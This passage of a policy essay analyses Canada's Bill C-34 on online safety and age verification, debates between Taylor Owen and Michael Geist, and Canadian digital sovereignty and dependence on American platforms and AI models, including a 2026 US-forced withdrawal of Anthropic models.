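The clearest sign of the American position is a US government submission to Britain, which Geist (2026) pointed out on the day Miller tabled the bill. In it, the US government opposed broad social media bans, strongly opposed rules that lead platforms to collect government ID, and was sceptical of using technology to estimate the ages of 13- to 16-year-olds. The submission covers much of what C-34 would do, though it was not about that bill.

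Miller says he won't trade the bill away. "Kids just aren't on the bargaining table," he told CTV (Van Dyk, 2026). He said protecting children was different from deciding how an industry distributes its money, and that he believed the Trump administration wanted to protect them too.

His distinction has some support. In late August Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, told the CBC that the Americans were focused on the "tax element" of Canada's streaming rules and understood why Canada would want to promote French-language material. But the Canadian Shield Institute's *Canadian sovereignty is an American trade irritant* (2026) points out that Greer's office was much harsher in its written list of trade barriers that March. Canada's chief negotiator also says his team was still fighting over those prominence rules on the last night of the August talks. The March list came out before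 C-34 existed, so the 2027 edition will be the first that could name it.

The companies have been milder, at least in public. Google Canada said it was committed to working with the government on higher safety standards, in a statement the Canadian Press carried in *QuickQuotes* (2026). It also spoke of giving parents "confidence and control", but C-34 as tabled gives parents no say over the age limit. Google may well support the bill's aims and still lobby against that part.

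### Age checks for everyone

Geist's main objection is that a platform can't keep out 15-year-olds without checking everybody else. He told the committee that this usually means users must hand over identity documents, which hackers may steal, or submit to a face scan. Scans can't reliably tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old and are less accurate for some racialized groups, so many young adults would have to show ID as well. Geist adds that the bill has no rule to keep Canadians' documents and face scans in the country, even though many age-checking companies are foreign.

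Owen in particular should worry that a law meant to give Canada more control over platforms could send a large amount of sensitive data abroad.

The burden on adults may be lighter than Geist fears. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicts that platforms will approve most adults based on their search and posting history, and will ask for photo ID or a face scan only from people close to 16. Everyone would still face some kind of check, and its intrusiveness would depend on rules that don't exist yet.

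Owen comes closest to replying in *Four things*, where he concedes a good deal. He writes that there are "no clean answers" and cites an Australian trial in which the best face-scanning systems misjudged people's ages by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average. He wanted Parliament to strengthen privacy law for young people before or alongside the bill, forbid platforms from requiring photo ID, and separate the age check from the platform wherever possible.

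For the last of these, he points to the EU's design, which can use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof. A bank, government or other body that already knows a person's age issues a credential to that person's phone. The phone can then prove to a platform that its owner is over 16 without revealing a name or birth date. This addresses much of the privacy objection, but most users must be able to get the credential easily, and somebody still has to check documents once. The bill Miller tabled, C-34, doesn't specify which methods will count, so Owen's reply defends the bill he wanted better than it defends C-34.

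Some of Owen's allies are uneasy too. OpenMedia, which organised the 2025 letter he signed, asked MPs in November to rethink the age-checking scheme, according to Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC*.

Geist would remove the ban, put safety standards in the Act, and restrict young people's access only to platforms that fail those standards. Like Owen, he wants to use access to young users to force better design, but Owen's moratorium would close platforms to under-16s until they meet safety standards. Geist's approach spares most people an age check. Owen would start with the restriction because he thinks parents shouldn't have to wait two or three years for a regulator.

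Owen and Geist disagree more sharply about parental consent. France's Constitutional Council struck down the core of a similar law in August, partly because parents had no say, and Geist thinks C-34 is vulnerable under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Owen is wary of broad exceptions for parental consent because children get around them easily and they do the most harm to children in unsafe homes. He may be right, but his position leaves the bill open to one of the objections that the French court upheld.

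### The bill in December 2026

C-34 is before the House of Commons heritage committee, which has one day of public testimony left and will consider amendments in the new year. The Liberals have a majority, so Miller can decide which changes to accept. He says he is open to amendments and has talked about extending the bill to large gaming platforms such as Roblox.

Emily Laidlaw, a University of Calgary law professor, has written with Owen in support of the Online Harms Act. To avoid the timing problem, she told the committee she would delay the age limit until the Commission can review safety plans and grant exemptions, MediaPolicy.ca reports. Platforms with good plans might then never have to check ages. She would also name addictive design and recommendation systems in the Act, so that companies know in advance what their plans must cover.

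The Conservatives are focusing on online hate and want a narrower definition of it. The bill doesn't order platforms to remove hateful posts, but the threat of large fines may lead them to remove too much. Owen, who also testified, asked Conservative MPs, "do I have a Charter right to receive amplified information?" His distinction is fair, since refusing to promote a post is different from deleting it, but a company worried about fines may delete the post anyway.

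## Dependence on American platforms and AI models

On February 12, 2026, Owen testified to the House of Commons science committee, which was studying artificial intelligence. A Bloc Québécois MP asked whether Canada can still claim strategic autonomy if a few companies, some of them foreign, control computing power and the basic AI models.

Owen told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research that his answer depended on what "strategic autonomy" and "digital sovereignty" mean, and he answered for news and information, the subject he knows best. He said Canada now relies largely on a few US platforms and a few US large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which would cause difficulties if someone used them against Canada. He thinks Canada needs both to build its own systems and to govern the foreign ones it uses, but "right now, we have neither".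 He called this a "twin deficiency", according to the committee's official transcript, *Evidence* (2026).

Without its own systems, Canada relies on services that the companies that own them, or the governments with power over those companies, can withdraw or attach conditions to. Without the means to govern foreign systems, Canada can keep a service but have no way to correct it. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, is an example of this second risk. Canada's privacy commissioner found that the companies behind it broke privacy law over sexualized deepfakes, but says he is powerless to stop the feature, according to the podcast notes in Audible's *Canada’s AI minister to Big Tech*.

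Fixing one deficiency would not fix the other. A government can fine a foreign company but can't make it keep offering a service, as Meta's news block showed. A Canadian chatbot could be just as dangerous for a suicidal teenager as an American one if nobody regulated it. But a government with a decent domestic alternative has less to fear when a foreign company threatens to leave, so it can enforce its laws more confidently.

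### Owen's account of American power

Owen made an early version of this argument in *How will Trump 2.0 impact AI?*, a few weeks after Trump won the November 2024 election. He described five worries he had heard during a week in Britain and Europe with people who work on technology and democracy, and argued for them himself.

Owen expected technology money and political power to join so closely that the interests of a few companies would become those of the US government. Other democracies would then struggle to govern technology in ways Washington disliked, because the administration could use trade agreements against them. He predicted that Canada's government, "whoever is in power", would give way on the digital services tax and the streaming and news laws once CUSMA reopened.

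Owen was right about the method and the tax, and largely right about the streaming payments. The news law has survived so far. He was too pessimistic in thinking that countries were unlikely to develop new digital policies during Trump's term, since Canada introduced bills on online safety and privacy in 2026.

In the same commentary, Owen made the case for building Canadian systems. Musk owned X and dominated satellite internet, so Owen asked whether Canada wanted to "hand our media infrastructure over to a single individual". He thought such worries might reopen a debate about national communications infrastructure that decades of globalization had pushed aside.

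After the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Taylor Owen described a "vibe-shift" in which governments were moving from regulating AI's risks to chasing foreign investment. He feared they would sideline debates about safety and democracy, according to McGill University's *Taylor Owen on Europe's Strategic AI Shift Amid Geopolitical Fractures* (2025). US Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press. Owen also blamed economic incentives. Some governments wanted the investment for their own reasons, so American pressure can't explain the whole change.

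By October 2025, Owen's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy was using stronger language. It held a two-day conference in Montreal called *Attention: Govern or Be Governed*, and the announcement, *Attention* (2025), describes "a newly radicalized United States as an active obstacle to regulation". The announcement is unsigned, so the phrase isn't necessarily Owen's. Britain, Australia and the EU all have online safety rules in effect, so US opposition doesn't make regulation impossible.

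### The report to the AI task force

Owen's January 2026 report to the minister is mostly about governing AI. Owen (2026), in *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, written with Helen A. Hayes, sets three priorities:

- **Citizen safety.** Companies would assess the risks of an AI system before and after releasing it, and a Digital Safety Commission could audit their algorithms. Chatbots would need procedures for users in crisis.
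- **Information ecosystem integrity.** Companies would label AI-generated content and give researchers secure access to data on social media and chatbots.
- **Democratic legitimacy.** People could move or delete their data, get a human to review important automated decisions, and complain to an ombudsperson. Citizens' assemblies could help shape AI policy.

Owen would do most of this by reviving two dead bills, extending the Online Harms Act to AI platforms and adding AI rules to the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, the privacy part of Bill C-27. He told the committee that both had cross-party support and could return quickly. He doesn't think Canada needs a general AI law yet, though he accepts that it may eventually need one.

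Ottawa has since taken a similar route. The Safe Social Media Act covers chatbots, and a separate Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act would update privacy law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes the policy as giving up comprehensive AI legislation in favour of domestic capacity, targeted laws and coalitions on particular issues. That fits Owen's advice, although it doesn't show that his advice was the reason.

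Owen bases his case for action partly on polls from the accounting firm KPMG, the pollster Leger, the telecom company Telus, the federal privacy commissioner, and the Canadian Digital Media Research Network, which published his Centre's 2025 election polling.

| What Canadians told pollsters | Share | Source Owen cites |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 32% | KPMG |
| They worry about their privacy | 89% | Privacy commissioner |
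| They fear AI will spread false information during elections | 78% | Leger |
| They are concerned about their children using AI chatbots | 70% | Leger |
| They support stronger governance of AI | 88% | Telus |
| They want government oversight for ethical and safe use | 85% | Leger |
| There should be penalties for AI-generated disinformation | 80% | Canadian Digital Media Research Network |

These are large majorities, but few people would tell a pollster that they oppose ethical and safe AI. The level of trust is less certain. Owen's report cites KPMG's finding that 46% of Canadians expressed trust in AI systems, but three weeks later he told MPs that only 34% were willing to trust them. The two figures may come from different survey questions. None of the results in the table concerns who owns the AI, so they show support for regulation but not that Canadians want to replace American systems.

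The report has little on sovereignty. Owen writes that digital sovereignty "demands not just infrastructure, but also governance". In a footnote, he adds that foreign platforms, rules and shareholder value largely determine Canada's digital ecosystem, which leaves Canadians vulnerable to "powerful, unpredictable, and uncontrollable foreign forces". He calls these forces uncontrollable even though the report is about how to control them. He also suggests that the government could support "sovereign, decentralized infrastructure for public interest media", but doesn't say what this infrastructure would be or how much it would cost.

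Owen also told MPs that he probably wouldn't have designed the task force that way and that it had a "directional focus", with few experts on governance or privacy and few people from civil society. In the notes for his February podcast episode, The Globe and Mail's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), he says that apart from the four members focused on safety, everyone "was there to talk growth".

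An MP raised the example of Patrick Pichette of Inovia Capital, a major investor in the Canadian AI company Cohere. Pichette had used his submission to urge Ottawa to make Cohere its national champion, with contracts worth over $1 billion each. Asked whether this was a conflict of interest, Owen said he couldn't speak for other members. Ottawa has since decided to invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, though that doesn't show that Pichette's advice was the cause.

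Owen still considered the task force meaningful, though insufficient, consultation. Ron Deibert, who directs the Citizen Lab, a digital security research group at the University of Toronto, refused to take part. He didn't want to "lend credibility to such flawed processes", according to the Citizen Lab's *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?* (2026).

### Gander and sovereign computing

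Owen advises Gander, a Canadian social network. According to Drescher's *Canada is building its own social network*, Ottawa creative director Ben Waldman started it because Trump's trade war and talk of a "51st state" made him worry about Canada's digital dependence. Gander bases its moderation on Canadian law and keeps Canadian users' data in Canada. It is a public benefit company, so its mandate includes social or environmental benefit as well as profit.

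By late January 2026 Gander had raised nearly $2 million from about 2,500 small investors. According to Marketing News Canada, it had 18,000 members from its test period and planned to launch nationally on July 1. That membership is respectable for a test, but it is fewer than one in every 2,000 Canadians. People join social networks largely because their friends are already there, so it is hard for a newcomer to replace Facebook, however good its principles are.

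Owen proposes a rule that would let people take their "social graph", the record of whom they are connected to, from one service to another. If Facebook had to hand that over in a usable form, switching to Gander would be easier. Such a rule for foreign platforms might therefore help a Canadian competitor more than a subsidy would. It could also benefit a company Owen advises.

It is unclear how much influence Owen has at Gander Social. BetaKit's *Arlene Dickinson and Amber Mac sever ties with Gander Social* reports that two well-known advisers left in January, one of them because she had never been able to see the product. Gander's advisers don't form an official board. BetaKit doesn't mention Owen, but its account suggests that Gander's advisers may not have much say in its decisions.

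The federal government is spending far more on computing power. Its $1-billion AI Compute Access Fund pays part of the bill when Canadian companies rent computing to develop and run AI. In the first phase, from March 2025, the fund paid 67% whether the provider was Canadian-owned or a foreign company's Canadian subsidiary, as long as the equipment and data stayed in Canada. Under the November 2026 rules, it pays up to 80% for Canadian-owned and controlled providers and up to 50% for foreign subsidiaries, according to *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* (McIntyre, 2026).

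At the full rates, a company with a $100,000 bill would pay $20,000 if the provider is Canadian and $50,000 if it is foreign. A Canadian provider could therefore charge two and a half times as much as a foreign one and cost the customer the same. This gives companies a strong incentive to buy Canadian, but it also weakens the pressure on Canadian providers to keep prices down.

Canadian ownership doesn't guarantee control. Geist notes that reliance on foreign chips, software and AI models is largely unavoidable. He also points to the US CLOUD Act, under which American courts can order a company to hand over data it holds abroad. The company must have sufficient links to the United States and control over the records, regardless of who owns it. A Canadian provider with American operations could therefore qualify for the 80% rate and still receive an American order for its customers' data.

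The sovereign part of the industry is also small. *Canadian AI* (Wilson and Chernomas, 2026) reports that proposed AI data centres in Canada would need more than 20 gigawatts of power, while Ottawa expects known sovereign AI proposals to reach roughly 850 megawatts by 2030. The sovereign share is therefore about 4%, though it could end up higher because many of the other proposals may never get built.

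Owen interviewed Evan Solomon, the AI minister, for a podcast episode released on July 7, 2026. The title, "We Won't be a Digital Colony", quotes Solomon's promise to big technology companies. The show's notes distinguish building technology from governing it, much as Owen did before the committee. In its June strategy, *AI for All*, the government promises a homegrown supercomputer by 2031 and 60% adoption of AI by 2034, but according to the notes the strategy "offers little" on how Ottawa will govern the technology. The notes describe the online safety and privacy bills as filling that gap and as the country's most ambitious technology policy move. They also mention critics who think the bills give one regulator too much power.

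### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

Users outside the United States lost access. Digital Journal's *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without sovereign tech* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, says Anthropic pulled the models from "foreign markets", and Canadian commentators treated Canada as one of them. It is less clear whether some foreign customers kept access or Americans lost it too.

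Owen doesn't appear to have used this case. The notes for his interview with Solomon, released six days after the models came back, link to a story about Canada's access to Anthropic's Mythos model but don't mention the withdrawal. The withdrawal is still a good test of his claim about dependence, because it shows that Washington can take away AI systems that people in other countries use.

Better Canadian regulation wouldn't have helped. Under Bill C-34, Canada could fine a company for unsafe design but couldn't make an American company disobey American export rules. The November computing rules wouldn't have helped much either, since a Canadian data centre can only run the models it has. A Canadian company's own model, running in Canada, would have been safer. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, used the episode to warn Europe against relying on foreign technology, a warning that also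 promotes Cohere.

The case only partly fits Owen's 2024 account of state and technology power merging, because the US government acted against a leading American company. Owen had warned, though, that companies on the wrong side of the political realignment might run into trouble. Canada can lose access even when the company wants to keep selling, because the company is subject to American law whether or not its executives are close to the president.

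The withdrawal lasted 19 days and involved two models from one company. Washington doesn't appear to have used it to get anything from Canada, so the withdrawal is better evidence that a cut-off can happen than that the United States would use one as a threat.

Geist, by contrast, argued in July that Canadians had worried about foreign control of their infrastructure and data but had overlooked the danger of being locked out of the most capable models, which could leave the country in AI's second tier. If he is right, good relations with Washington become more valuable, and passing technology laws that Washington dislikes becomes riskier for Canada.

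### Objections and alternatives

Many people in the field doubt that Canada can replace American AI. At the same hearing as Owen, Steven Murphy, president of Ontario Tech University, said large language models weren't a realistic niche for Canada to own, given the big American cloud companies. He would rather develop applications for energy, mining and advanced manufacturing. *Canada's AI sovereignty question is a supply chain question* (Potter, 2026) reports a similar view from speakers at Microsoft and Cohere, who said Canada should decide which parts of AI it must control instead of building everything at home. Microsoft has an obvious interest in that view, but Cohere's support means more because it stands to gain from a push to build in Canada.

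Owen only partly answers this objection. He wants Canadian systems, but told MPs that others could speak better about the infrastructure those systems would need. His regulatory proposals don't depend on replacing American systems, so the objection mainly affects his case for Canadian ones, which is the least developed part of his argument.

In BetaKit's *Q&A*, the writer and activist Cory Doctorow proposes a cheaper approach. Canada would repeal its anti-circumvention law, which restricts breaking the digital locks on products, so that Canadians could modify American technology. This might work well for a phone or a tractor, but it would help less with a chatbot, because the model runs on the company's own servers.

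Geist argues that the government is wrong to treat infrastructure spending as the main answer, because such spending is unlikely to prevent a loss of autonomy and control. Owen largely agrees. He told the committee that investment alone wasn't a strategy for adoption, and his report treats governance as part of sovereignty.

Geist's complaint about the term "digital sovereignty" is harder for Owen to answer. In *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 251*, Geist (2025) says the term's meaning is opaque and that people often use it to reframe policies they have long supported. Owen does this to some extent. He was advising Ottawa on online harms in 2022, and most of his task force report would make sense even if every AI company were Canadian. Sovereignty gives him another reason for much the same policies. It may be a good reason, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the policies are bad.

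Another objection is that Canada would replace American influence with European influence. Owen's report relies heavily on EU law as a model for audits, AI labels, researchers' access to data and the right to move data between services. Canada has no vote on that law. Owen doesn't answer the objection directly, but he also draws on California, Britain, Australia and South Korea, and says his Centre's work aims at a "uniquely Canadian mix of public priorities". Parliament could amend or drop a borrowed rule, and Europe hasn't threatened Canada with a 50% tariff over the rules it chooses.

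Europe may be a less dependable model than Owen needs. His case for enforcing C-34 relies partly on Britain and the EU having similar rules, yet after Paris he saw governments putting investment ahead of regulation. If Europe weakens its rules, Canada will find it harder to hold out alone.
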